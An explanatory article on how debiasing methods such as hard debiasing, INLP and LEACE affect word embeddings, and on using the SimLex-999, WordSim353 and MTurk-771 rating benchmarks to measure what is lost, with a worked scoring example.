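# Evaluating debiased word embeddings with similarity and relatedness benchmarks: SimLex-999, WordSim353 and MTurk-771

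## Word embeddings, debiasing and the need to check what was lost

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs, and words with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. Because people wrote the text, the vectors also reflect human stereotypes. In one popular set, for example, *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*. Debiasing methods alter the vectors to remove information about gender or another protected attribute, such as race or age. This can also damage the vectors, so researchers usually also check how well the altered vectors still agree with people's ratings of word pairs, using lists such as SimLex-999, WordSim353 and MTurk-771.

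### How a vector represents a word

The idea behind embeddings goes back to the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar sentences.

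The simplest word embedding is a list of counts of nearby words. In a Wikipedia corpus, Jurafsky and Martin find *computer* near *digital* 1,670 times, *data* 1,683 times and *pie* 5 times, so on those three dimensions the vector for *digital* is (1670, 1683, 5). The vector for *information* is (3325, 3982, 5), and the vector for *cherry* is (2, 8, 442). Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe learn shorter vectors, often of 300 numbers, in which no single number has an obvious meaning. These embeddings are static, which means that a word has the same vector in every context, so *mouse* has one vector for both the animal and the computer device. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new vector each time a word occurs.

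Static embeddings are an old technology but are still in use. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released updated GloVe vectors, arguing that static embeddings remain valuable for low-resource settings, low computational demands and interpretability.

The usual score for how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

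Here u · v is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. With the counts above, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of 0.996, while *digital* and *cherry* have one of 0.018. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of vector length. The vector for *information* is more than twice as long as the one for *digital* because its counts are higher, but the two point in almost the same direction. Many researchers rescale every vector to length 1 beforehand, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

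### The gender direction

Differences between word vectors also carry meaning. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News text, in which *man* minus *woman* roughly equals both *king* minus *queen* and *computer programmer* minus *homemaker*.

The simplest gender direction is therefore *she* minus *he*. The dot product of a word's vector with this difference gives the word's position along this direction. Among occupations, *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* lay furthest toward *she*, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* furthest toward *he*. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers how stereotyped each occupation was, and the answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with these positions. (Spearman correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1.)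 So the positions agree with the stereotypes people recognize, but only moderately.

A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction because words can have other uses. *Man* is also a verb and an exclamation, and one can *grandfather* a regulation but not *grandmother* it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the vector differences for ten pairs, among them *woman*–*man*, *daughter*–*son* and *Mary*–*John*, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explained most of the variation, and they used it as the gender direction. In a similar analysis in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component held about 48% of the variance and that it took ten to pass 93%, so a single gender direction is a convenient approximation.

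Removing a direction takes one line of algebra. Let w be a vector of length 1 along the direction, and x the vector of a word. The projected vector is

x' = x − (x · w) w

The dot product x · w is the distance that x extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much of w from x. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 0.5), then x · w = 1, so x' = (0.4, −0.3). The dot product of x' with w is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so x' has no component along w. The component of x at right angles to w is unchanged.

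Similarities do not stay as they were. If x and y both go through the projection, their new dot product is

x' · y' = x · y − (x · w)(y · w)

Projecting out the gender direction lowers the dot product of two words on the same side of it and raises the dot product of two words on opposite sides, even when neither word is gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated how much of a pair's similarity disappears after projecting out gender and rescaling the vectors to length 1. The share was 67% for *receptionist* and *softball*, but −1% for *pitcher* and *softball*, whose similarity hardly changed.

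Those two results are what debiasing is meant to achieve. But the same algebra applies to every pair, including words that are close for good reasons. *Mathematician* and *geometry* both lean strongly male in these vectors, but they are also similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Only testing can show whether the projection leaves enough of such similarities intact.

### Methods of debiasing

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, uses the projection to remove the gender component from neutral words such as *nurse*, but not from words that are gendered by definition, such as *father*. To separate the two groups, the researchers compiled 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words out of three million. A further step, equalizing, adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* until the two differ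 only along the gender direction, which puts *babysit* equally close to both. The researchers point out that equalizing also removes the special sense of *grandfather* in *grandfather a regulation*. They also offer a softer version that removes less bias but stays closer to the original vectors.

The selectivity depends on the classifier. If it misclassifies a stereotyped word as gendered, that word keeps its bias. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, avoid this problem by retraining the embedding from scratch. In their GN-GloVe, each vector has two parts, w = [w(a); w(g)], where w(g) is a single number reserved for gender and w(a) holds the remaining numbers. GN-GloVe adds two terms to the usual GloVe training objective. One pushes male and female words apart in w(g), and the other pushes neutral words toward zero along the gender direction in w(a).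 A user can then keep w(g) or drop it. However, *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes retraining as difficult and resource-intensive for large corpora.

Some debiasing methods train an encoder, a small neural network that turns each existing word vector into a new one. In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) aim to remove the male association from words like *doctor* but keep it in words like *beard*. They sort example words into four lists (feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical) and penalize the encoder when feminine or masculine words lose their gender or when neutral or stereotypical words show any. A second network, the decoder, must rebuild the original vector from the new one, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. In tuning,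 they found that reconstruction got worse as they gave the gender penalties more weight.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns from data which directions to remove. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to tell male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words apart, project out the directions it used, train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common group. On GloVe vectors they ran 35 rounds. INLP applies the same projection to every word, so *mother* and *father* lose gender information along with *nurse*. They argue for many rounds because people cannot guess all the subtle ways an embedding encodes gender. They say dozens to hundreds of directions are relevant.

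Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argue that one direction is enough if it is the right one. The classifier in INLP sets its boundary mainly by the words at the edges of the two groups, so removing its direction can leave the bulk of each group apart. Mean projection uses the difference between the groups' average vectors instead:

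w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, rescaled to length 1

This projection makes the two averages equal. In one comparison, a single round of mean projection stopped linear classifiers from recovering gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can achieve no lower average loss than one that ignores the vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) adds that a linear score may still carry some information about which of two people belongs to which group. The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) uses the linear map, with an optional shift, that makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. It rescales the data so that variance is equal in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. A formula gives this map directly,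 without iterative training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* still uses LEACE as its main method for erasing an attribute across a whole dataset.

### Why a bias test needs a companion

Replacing every vector in an embedding with zeros would remove all gender bias. The dot product with any gender direction would be 0, and a classifier could only guess a word's gender because every word would give it the same input. But the words *doctor*, *spinach* and *Tuesday* would also become identical, and the cosine between any two of them would be undefined because computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

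The zero embedding satisfies the condition in the *LEACE* proof. A map of the form Px + b hides the attribute from linear classifiers exactly when the matrix P sends the covariance between vectors and attribute to zero, and P = 0 does that for any data. *LEACE* rules it out by also requiring the smallest possible change to the vectors. Other debiasing work pairs its bias target with a similar requirement. Bolukbasi and colleagues list maintaining the embedding's utility as a goal alongside reducing bias, and Ravfogel and colleagues want the projected vectors to stay informative for later tasks. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) lists bias reduction and utility preservation as separate conditions in its problem statement.

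Debiasing can easily cause milder versions of the zero embedding's failure. Kresin and colleagues removed gender components one after another from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first removal brought direct bias, the average size of neutral words' component along the gender direction, almost to zero. Further removals could reduce direct bias only a little more, but they kept moving the vectors away from their original positions and generally replaced more of each word's nearest neighbors. The amount removed also depends on the method. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's vectors to erase part-of-speech information, while the LEACE method removed 17.

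How far debiasing moves a word's vector is only a rough guide to harm, because debiasing is supposed to move vectors. *Receptionist*, for example, should end up with different neighbors. To tell whether a change is good or bad, researchers need a standard from outside the embedding, and human ratings of word pairs are the most readily available.

### Three questions

It helps to ask separately whether the vectors are still useful, whether the bias is gone, and whether the application is fair. Researchers answer these questions with intrinsic evaluations, which test the vectors themselves, and downstream evaluations, which test a system that uses the vectors for some task.

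Carlson and colleagues tested the usefulness of their new GloVe vectors in two ways. They checked the vectors against the human ratings in WordSim353 and SimLex-999, which they call direct evaluation. They also used the vectors in a system that finds the names of people, places and organizations in text, and measured how well the system worked.

Researchers usually test for remaining bias intrinsically, by examining the vectors themselves. They measure what remains along the gender direction, or train a probe, a classifier that predicts gender from the debiased vectors. The result depends on the probe. Ravfogel and colleagues state that INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use and offers no protection against nonlinear classifiers.

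Removing gender information from vectors does not guarantee that an application using them will be fair. The *LEACE* experiments include a system that predicts people's professions from BERT vectors of their short biographies. Bias is measured by the TPR gap, the difference between women and men in the share of people in a profession, such as nurses, whom the system identifies correctly. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced the gap, combined over all professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. Both systems used the same erased vectors, so a test of the vectors alone could not have distinguished them.

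SimLex-999, WordSim353 and MTurk-771 test only whether an embedding is useful, and they contain no measure of bias. Kaneko and Bollegala note that a biased embedding can agree closely with the human ratings. The benchmarks are also a narrow test of usefulness, since they check only whether cosine similarities rank word pairs in the same order as people do. It is therefore important to know what those people were judging.

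## What the human raters judged in each benchmark

Raters for WordSim353 and MTurk-771 judged relatedness, which is how strongly two things are associated, while raters for SimLex-999 judged similarity, which is how alike two things are in kind. Clothes and closets go together but differ in material and function, so *clothes*–*closet* has an average rating of 8.00 out of 10 in WordSim353 but only 1.96 in SimLex-999. A coast and a shore are almost the same thing, so *coast*–*shore* is rated highly in both, at 9.10 in WordSim353 and 9.00 in SimLex-999.

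### Similarity and relatedness

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), in *SimLex-999*, use cars to illustrate the difference between similarity and relatedness. A car is similar to a bike because both have wheels and carry people, and it is related to petrol because petrol fuels it. They criticize WordSim353 as a test of similarity because it rates *coffee* and *cup* higher than *car* and *train*, so an embedding scores lower if it gives *coffee* and *cup* dissimilar vectors because they are different kinds of thing.

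Similarity and association often occur together. Hill and his co-authors compared how strongly people associate the words in a large set of associated pairs with how close those words are in WordNet, a dictionary database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". The Spearman correlation was 0.65. But more than 10% of the pairs, including *refrigerator*–*food*, had a WordNet similarity below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that are similar but only weakly associated are harder to find, and the best examples match a common word with a rare synonym, such as *camel*–*dromedary*.

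Because of this overlap, an embedding that captures only relatedness can still do fairly well on a list of similarity ratings, unless the list includes enough pairs like *clothes*–*closet*.

### WordSim353

WordSim353 was first used to check the word-relatedness scores that a search program needed against human judgment. Finkelstein, Gabrilovich and colleagues described the program in *Placing Search in Context*, a 2001 conference paper that they revised in 2002. The program used the text around a highlighted phrase to improve a web search, so someone who highlighted *jaguar* in an article about the motor industry would get results about cars.

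Earlier work had used a list of only 30 noun pairs. Finkelstein and colleagues prepared a more varied list of about 350 pairs, including those 30. The new ratings of the 30 pairs had a 95% correlation with the old ones, so people's judgments of these pairs were stable. The program's own word vectors, which had one number for each of 27 topics, had only a 41% correlation with the human ratings of the full list.

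According to the data page Gabrilovich maintains, *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (2002), one group of 13 people rated the first 153 pairs in WordSim353 and another group of 16 rated the other 200. All had a near-native command of English and used a scale on which 0 meant no relation at all and 10 meant that the words were very closely related or the same. The usual combined file joins the two groups' lists of average ratings, so if one group gave higher ratings than the other, that difference is part of the ranking that researchers try to match.

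The WordSim353 instructions mixed similarity and relatedness. Hill and colleagues point out that raters had to assign a "similarity score" on a scale whose top stood for words that were "VERY closely related". The instructions also told them to count opposites as similar. In practice, people rated relatedness, giving *movie*–*theater* 7.7 and *Maradona*–*football* 8.62. The benchmark's name has helped prolong the confusion, and Hill and colleagues cite several papers that call it a similarity dataset.

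RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, describes a version of WordSim353 with 351 pairs and notes that the original list contained *money*–*cash* twice.

### MTurk-771, and the other MTurk

MTurk-771 is named after Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Halawi, Dror and colleagues created it for *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints* (2012) to test a new method for scoring relatedness, because they wanted more word pairs than existing lists offered. They define relatedness broadly, including similarity, part–whole relations, opposites and things that people use together.

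They chose the pairs from WordNet, which they treated as a network of nouns. A link in this network joins two synonyms, a part and its whole (*leg*–*table*), or a thing and its category (*table*–*furniture*). They sampled pairs one to four links apart. To make sure raters would know the words, they dropped any pair containing a word with fewer than 40 million results on Yahoo's search engine.

Synonyms are similar as well as related, and so are many pairs made up of a thing and its category. An embedding that is good at similarity should therefore get many of these pairs right, even though the raters judged relatedness. The list contains only nouns in common use.

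Workers rated the pairs in batches of 50, on a scale from 1 ("not related") to 5 ("highly related"), and each pair received about 20 ratings. Every batch included ten trap pairs with obvious answers, either synonyms or completely unrelated words. The researchers discarded a batch if the worker got more than one trap wrong. Random guessing on ten either-or questions would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time (11/1024), so the traps should catch almost all careless or automated work. They would not catch an attentive worker with an unusual idea of relatedness.

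A score reported for "MTurk" may come from a different benchmark than MTurk-771. In 2011, Radinsky and colleagues published a list of 287 pairs, also rated by Mechanical Turk workers, with about 23 ratings per pair. Halawi and colleagues call this list MTURK-287 and tested their method on both lists. It scored 0.737 on the 287 pairs and 0.727 on the 771, while an older method scored 0.61 and 0.606. Because scores on the two lists can be this close, a reader needs the number of pairs or the citation to tell which list a paper used. The lists are still not interchangeable, since a third method in the same comparison scored 0.677 on the shorter list and 0.619 on the longer one.

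### SimLex-999

Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to separate similarity from relatedness. They started with about 72,000 word pairs from a University of South Florida experiment in which people saw a word and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. The words in each pair are associated to some degree, but the pairs vary widely in similarity. They sampled 900 of these pairs and made the other 99 by recombining the same words at random, keeping only combinations that nobody had produced in the experiment.

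SimLex-999 has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. The researchers never paired different parts of speech, such as *white* and *rabbit*, because they thought people would find their similarity hard to judge. They also balanced concrete and abstract words, and left out capitalized words, including names like *Maradona*.

The instructions introduced similarity through synonyms and contrasted it with association, without defining it formally. Before starting, each rater had to pick the most similar pair from a set such as *bread*–*butter*, *bread*–*toast* and *stale*–*bread*. All three pairs are associated, but only one is clearly similar. Raters answered more of these questions later in the task.

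The raters were 500 US residents on Mechanical Turk who said they were native English speakers. Each used sliders from 0 to 6 to rate 119 word pairs, shown six or seven at a time, and about 50 people rated each pair. The researchers corrected the ratings of 32 people who consistently rated too high or too low, and dropped 99 people who disagreed too much with the rest or failed a check question. At least 36 raters remained for every pair. The researchers then averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 10.

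How raters score opposites depends heavily on the instructions. In SimLex-999, the pairs that WordNet lists as opposites have an average rating of 1.72, with *smart*–*dumb* at 0.60. Synonyms average 7.70, even though they are less strongly associated than opposites. An embedding that places opposites close together therefore loses points on SimLex-999, though it would gain them under the WordSim353 instructions.

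To test whether SimLex-999 has lower ratings for related words only because it contains different words, Hill and colleagues asked 100 more people to rate the WordSim353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07, and the new ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the old ones. The choice of words cannot explain this drop, because the pairs were the same. The instructions may not explain all of it, because the raters and the layout of the questions had also changed.

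SimLex-999 was hard for the embeddings of the time. Hill and colleagues tested three, all trained on Wikipedia:

| Embedding | WordSim353 | SimLex-999 | The 333 most associated pairs in SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2012) | 0.623 | 0.098 | −0.037 |
| Collobert and Weston (2008) | 0.494 | 0.268 | 0.07 |
| word2vec (2013) | 0.655 | 0.414 | 0.26 |

The last column supports their explanation that relatedness causes errors in the embeddings. Words that often appear together in text tend to get similar vectors, whether or not they mean similar things, so the errors should be worst for strongly associated pairs.

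### The division of WordSim353 into two subsets

Some papers report separate similarity and relatedness scores for WordSim353. The split comes from *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2009). They write that they would ideally have had one set of ratings for similarity and another for relatedness. Without these, they sorted the existing pairs instead.

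Two people labeled each pair as synonyms, opposites, identical words, a thing and its category, a part and its whole, or none of these. They agreed on 80% of the labels (a kappa of 0.77, which corrects for agreement by chance). The researchers then formed three groups:

- Similar pairs are synonyms, opposites, identical words, or a thing and its category.
- Related pairs are a part and its whole, or pairs with the label "none of these" and an average rating above 5.
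- Unrelated pairs have the label "none of these" and an average rating of 5 or less.

The similarity subset contains the similar pairs, the relatedness subset contains the related pairs, and both contain the unrelated pairs because each needs some low ratings for an embedding to match. The copy of the released files that accompanies Reichelt (2024), *Restore word pair similarity files*, has 203 pairs in the similarity subset and 252 in the relatedness subset. If the two subsets cover all 353 pairs, they must share 102. That is about half of the similarity subset and 40% of the relatedness subset, so the two scores are far from independent.

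The division can still show differences that are not visible in the full list. Agirre and colleagues compared two ways of building word vectors from web text. One counted the individual words near a target word, and the other counted whole sequences of surrounding words.

| Method | All of WordSim353 | Similarity subset | Relatedness subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual nearby words | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
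| Whole surrounding sequences | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The first method looks slightly better on the full list, but the subsets show that it is better at relatedness and worse at similarity. This makes sense because two words that fit into exactly the same sequence can usually replace each other, unlike words that only share a topic.

The similarity subset is nevertheless a weak substitute for SimLex-999. Its ratings are the original ones, from people who were judging relatedness. Hill and colleagues add that it has no pairs that are related but dissimilar, since those all went into the other subset. The pairs with high ratings are therefore all related and those with low ratings all unrelated, so an embedding that captured only relatedness would do well. Their new ratings of the WordSim353 pairs fit this account. Ratings under the two sets of instructions correlated at 0.73 on the similarity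 subset but only 0.38 on the relatedness subset.

### Rater agreement and the highest possible score

When people rate a pair differently, no embedding can match all of their ratings, so researchers often treat the agreement between raters as a ceiling for the score. The several ways to measure agreement give very different numbers.

The most common measure of agreement between raters is the average Spearman correlation across all pairs of raters. Hill and colleagues report 0.611 for WordSim353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999, but the comparison may favor SimLex-999 because they had dropped raters who disagreed with the rest. Agreement in SimLex-999 also varied by word type, from 0.79 for adjectives to 0.72 for verbs and 0.61 for nouns, so for nouns it was no higher than in WordSim353.

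A benchmark score compares an embedding with the average of all raters, so a fairer human equivalent is the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. This is 0.756 for WordSim353 and 0.78 for SimLex-999. It is higher than the correlation between two individual raters because averaging cancels out part of each person's error.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a value that all raters share and a random error, and that the errors are independent. If two raters have a correlation of r, then one rater's correlation with the average of k others is

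r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

For WordSim353, r is 0.611 and k is 12 or 15, depending on the group. The formula gives about 0.76, very close to the real figure.

Neither number is a true ceiling. Under the same model, an embedding that matched the shared value perfectly would have a correlation with the average of n raters of

√(r / (r + (1 − r)/n))

That is about 0.98 for WordSim353 and 0.99 for SimLex-999. A single rater scores lower because of errors that an embedding need not share. Some methods do score above the supposed ceilings, as Halawi and colleagues did when they reached 0.85 on WordSim353 by combining their method with another. Such a score means that the method predicts the average opinion better than a typical individual does, which is a much weaker claim than that it understands words better than people do.

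Halawi and colleagues measured agreement for MTurk-771 differently and got a much higher figure, 0.8957. They split the raters of each pair into two groups of ten, averaged the ratings in each group and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. The reported figure is the mean over 1,000 random splits. Averaging the ratings removes most of the individual error before the groups are compared. The simple model can convert each benchmark's figures into the other forms. In this table, values marked with ≈ are estimates from that model, and the rest are measurements.

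| Benchmark | Two raters | One rater and the average of the others | Two groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | 0.611 | 0.756 | ≈ 0.94 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 | ≈ 0.95 |
| MTurk-771 | ≈ 0.46 | ≈ 0.66 | 0.896 |

When agreement is measured the same way for all three benchmarks, the MTurk-771 raters probably agreed less than the raters for the other two. The estimates are rough, partly because different workers rated different batches and some tended to give higher ratings than others. Each pair has about 20 ratings, so the averages are still reliable enough to use.

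Halawi and colleagues found that raters agreed most about word pairs at the two ends of the scale. Halawi and colleagues' method made somewhat larger errors on pairs that people disagreed about (a correlation of 0.18). Some disagreement reflects ambiguity in the pairs themselves, and Hill and colleagues give the example of *knife*–*fork*. The two are alike because both are cutlery, but comparing one piece of cutlery with another also draws attention to their differences.

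### Choosing a benchmark

Of the three benchmarks, only SimLex-999 can show whether an embedding separates similar words from words that are merely related. If debiasing moved *clothes* closer to *closet*, the SimLex-999 score would tend to fall, while a relatedness score might rise. SimLex-999 is also the only one with sets of verb and adjective pairs that researchers can score separately. Damage to adjective vectors could go unnoticed on MTurk-771, which has no adjectives.

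WordSim353 is better for detecting damage to associations between different kinds of things, such as *movie*–*theater*, and it includes names. It has been in use for a long time, so results are easy to compare with older work. But it is small, and its pairs do not represent the vocabulary systematically. MTurk-771 has more than twice as many relatedness ratings, so it can reveal smaller changes, and its pairs cover WordNet's noun relations more systematically. It is the best of the three for checking whether ordinary nouns are still linked to the words for their parts and categories.

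Some papers average the benchmark scores into one total, which can conceal the changes researchers are looking for. The embeddings by Huang and colleagues and by Collobert and Weston have similar averages across WordSim353 and SimLex-999 (0.36 and 0.38), but the first scores 0.13 higher on WordSim353 and 0.17 lower on SimLex-999. A debiasing method that raised the similarity score and lowered the relatedness score by the same amount would likewise leave the average unchanged. Halawi and colleagues kept their scores separate even though all three of their lists measured relatedness, because the lists had come from different procedures.

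Which score matters more depends on what the embedding is for. Hill and colleagues associate similarity with tasks such as building a thesaurus or translating text, and relatedness with tasks such as sorting documents by topic. Improving one does not require improving the other equally. In *Specializing Word Embeddings for Similarity or Relatedness* (2015), Kiela, Hill and Clark adapted embeddings to one or the other, and the adapted versions matched human judgments better than general-purpose ones did. For sorting news articles by topic, a small drop on SimLex-999 may be acceptable, but the same drop on WordSim353 and MTurk-771 would be a reason to look more closely.

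## Computing the score before and after debiasing

To measure how debiasing affects an embedding's agreement with human ratings, researchers compute the benchmark score with the original vectors and again with the debiased ones. They should keep everything else the same, including the word pairs, spelling rules and type of correlation, because changes to these can also affect the score.

### The procedure

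1. Fix the vocabulary and letter case. Decide which words count as available, and whether *Maradona* in the benchmark may match *maradona* in the embedding.
2. List the pairs for which both versions of the embedding have vectors for both words.
3. Compute the cosine of each listed pair with the original vectors.
4. Rank the pairs by human rating and, separately, by cosine. Tied pairs share the average of their ranks, so two pairs tied for fourth and fifth place both get 4.5.
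5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the same pairs with the debiased vectors.
7. Report both scores and the coverage, which is the number of pairs scored out of the number in the benchmark.

Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, calculated on ranks instead of the original values. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

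ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. With ties, the shortcut is only approximate, so it is safer to correlate the averaged ranks directly. Many scripts use SciPy, a scientific library for Python, which also returns a p-value. This roughly indicates how often two unrelated lists would give a correlation at least as strong. It does not test whether debiasing changed the score.

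Letter case matters most for WordSim353, because it includes names. A case-sensitive search for *Maradona* fails in an embedding that has only lower-case words. Ignoring case fixes this, but if an embedding has several capitalizations of a word, the software has to choose one. It often takes the first one in the file, which is normally the most frequent. If the debiasing script saved the words in a different order, the run after debiasing may use the vector of a different capitalization.

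The original and debiased vectors need the same preparation. Rescaling a vector to length 1 doesn't change its cosines with other vectors, but subtracting the average vector from every word vector does, even without debiasing. A researcher who centers the debiased vectors should therefore center the originals too.

### How one projection changes a cosine

For methods that project out a gender direction, a short formula gives the new cosine of any pair. Let x and y be word vectors of length 1 with cosine c, and let g be the gender direction, also of length 1. The gender components of the two words are a = x · g and b = y · g. Projecting both words changes their dot product from c to c − ab. It also shortens the vectors, because the squared length of the projected x is

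x' · x' = 1 − 2a² + a² = 1 − a²

and that of the projected y is 1 − b². Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the new cosine:

c' = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this expression for their figures on *receptionist* and *softball*.

The −ab term is the same change as in the dot product. The denominator also moves cosines away from zero, because it now uses only the length that remains after the gender component is removed. A cosine can therefore change even if only one of the words has a gender component. For example, with a = 0.30 and b = 0, a cosine of c = 0.50 rises to 0.52.

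When a and b are small, the change is approximately

c' − c ≈ c(a² + b²)/2 − ab

Each term multiplies two small numbers, so the change is much smaller than the components. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average size of the gender component was 0.08 across 327 occupations. If two words have components of that size and a cosine of 0.50, the projection lowers the cosine to 0.497 when the components have the same sign and raises it to 0.510 when they have opposite signs. Ravfogel and colleagues counted words as neutral if their component was below 0.03. For two such words with vectors of length 1, the cosine changes by less than 0.002. One projection will therefore hardly affect the score on a benchmark made up mostly of pairs like these, even if it changes the cosine between words like *nurse* and *receptionist* much more.

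Removing many directions can have a much larger effect. If the directions are at right angles, the same formula works with ab replaced by the sum of the products over all directions, and a² and b² by the sums of the squares. Suppose that two words with a cosine of 0.50 each have components of size 0.08 along 35 directions. The squares add up to 0.224 for each word. The new cosine could be anything from 0.36, if the two words' components have the same sign along every direction, to 0.93, if they have opposite signs along every direction.

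Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one projection changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their gender components. This bound does not apply to cosines. If both words have a gender component of 0.30, the distance between them stays the same, but a cosine of 0.50 falls to 0.45. The benchmarks use cosines, so a method can preserve distances well and still change the score.

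### An example with five pairs

The numbers and the human ranking in this example are invented. Negative components lean female and positive ones lean male. The projection applies to every word.

| Pair, from highest to lowest human rating | Gender components | Cosine before | Cosine after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *coast*–*shore* | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
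| *nurse*–*doctor* | −0.30, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 3 | 2 |
| *bread*–*butter* | 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2 | 3 |
| *nurse*–*lady* | −0.30, −0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 |
| *clothes*–*closet* | −0.10, −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 5 | 4 |

For *nurse*–*doctor*, the product of the components is −0.045, so the numerator rises from 0.50 to 0.545. The denominator is √(0.91 × 0.9775) = 0.943, and the new cosine is 0.58. For *nurse*–*lady*, the product is 0.135, which lowers the numerator to 0.345. The denominator is 0.852, and the new cosine is 0.40. The other three cosines change by less than 0.003.

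Before debiasing, the embedding ranks *nurse*–*doctor* and *bread*–*butter* in the wrong order. Each is one rank away from its human rank, so Σd² = 2 and the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The projection corrects that mistake but wrongly puts *nurse*–*lady* below *clothes*–*closet*. Σd² is again 2 and the score is still 0.90.

The score is the same, but four of the five pairs have changed rank. Debiasing can therefore change the vectors, and even which pairs are misranked, without changing the score. The Spearman correlation between the old and new cosines is 0.80, lower than either version's correlation with the human ranking. This correlation is worth reporting beside the two scores, since the cosines are already available. A list of the pairs that moved most is also useful, because readers can then judge whether those changes were intended.

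These numbers depend only on the words in the benchmark. The correlation between the old and new cosines could be 1 even if debiasing had completely changed the vector of a word that appears in none of the pairs.

### Missing words and coverage

Suppose the debiased file in the example has no vector for *coast*. If the researcher scores all five pairs before debiasing but only the other four afterward, the score appears to fall from 0.90 to 0.80. But the score on those four pairs is 0.80 both before and after debiasing. The whole drop comes from losing an easy pair, so the researcher should fix the list of pairs before computing either score.

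Some software keeps pairs with missing words and gives them a made-up value, such as a cosine of zero or, in an R function documented as *eval similarity correlation*, a value slightly beyond the range of the real ones. These pairs then rank at or near the bottom, regardless of how people rated them. In the example, giving *coast*–*shore* a cosine of zero reduces the original score from 0.90 to −0.10. This penalty might make sense for measuring how well an embedding covers the language, but it is a poor way to measure damage from debiasing. Skipping these pairs and reporting the coverage is better.

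The opposite problem arises with fastText, which can build a vector for any string of letters from shorter pieces of it. According to the migration guide for Gensim, a Python library for word embeddings, checking whether a fastText model contains a word always returns true, even if the word was not in the training data. A script that measures coverage this way will report 100%, so it should check the list of training words instead.

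Researchers often shorten the vocabulary to save time or remove noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding and discarded entries such as those with capital letters, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They note that this smaller vocabulary made their scores lower than previously published ones. The comparison before and after debiasing is still fair because both versions have the same words, but neither score is comparable with one from the full embedding. Software can also limit the vocabulary without the researcher noticing, for example by searching only the first 300,000 words in a file by default.

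A count of scored pairs is hard to interpret without the total. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced LEOPARD, a debiasing method that learns a projection meant to hide gender from both linear and nonlinear classifiers. They evaluated it on 196 of the 353 pairs in WordSim353 (56%), keeping those with both words among GloVe's 150,000 most frequent and with "human similarity ratings available". Missing words alone seem unlikely to explain the loss of the other 157 pairs, because the list contains mostly everyday words.

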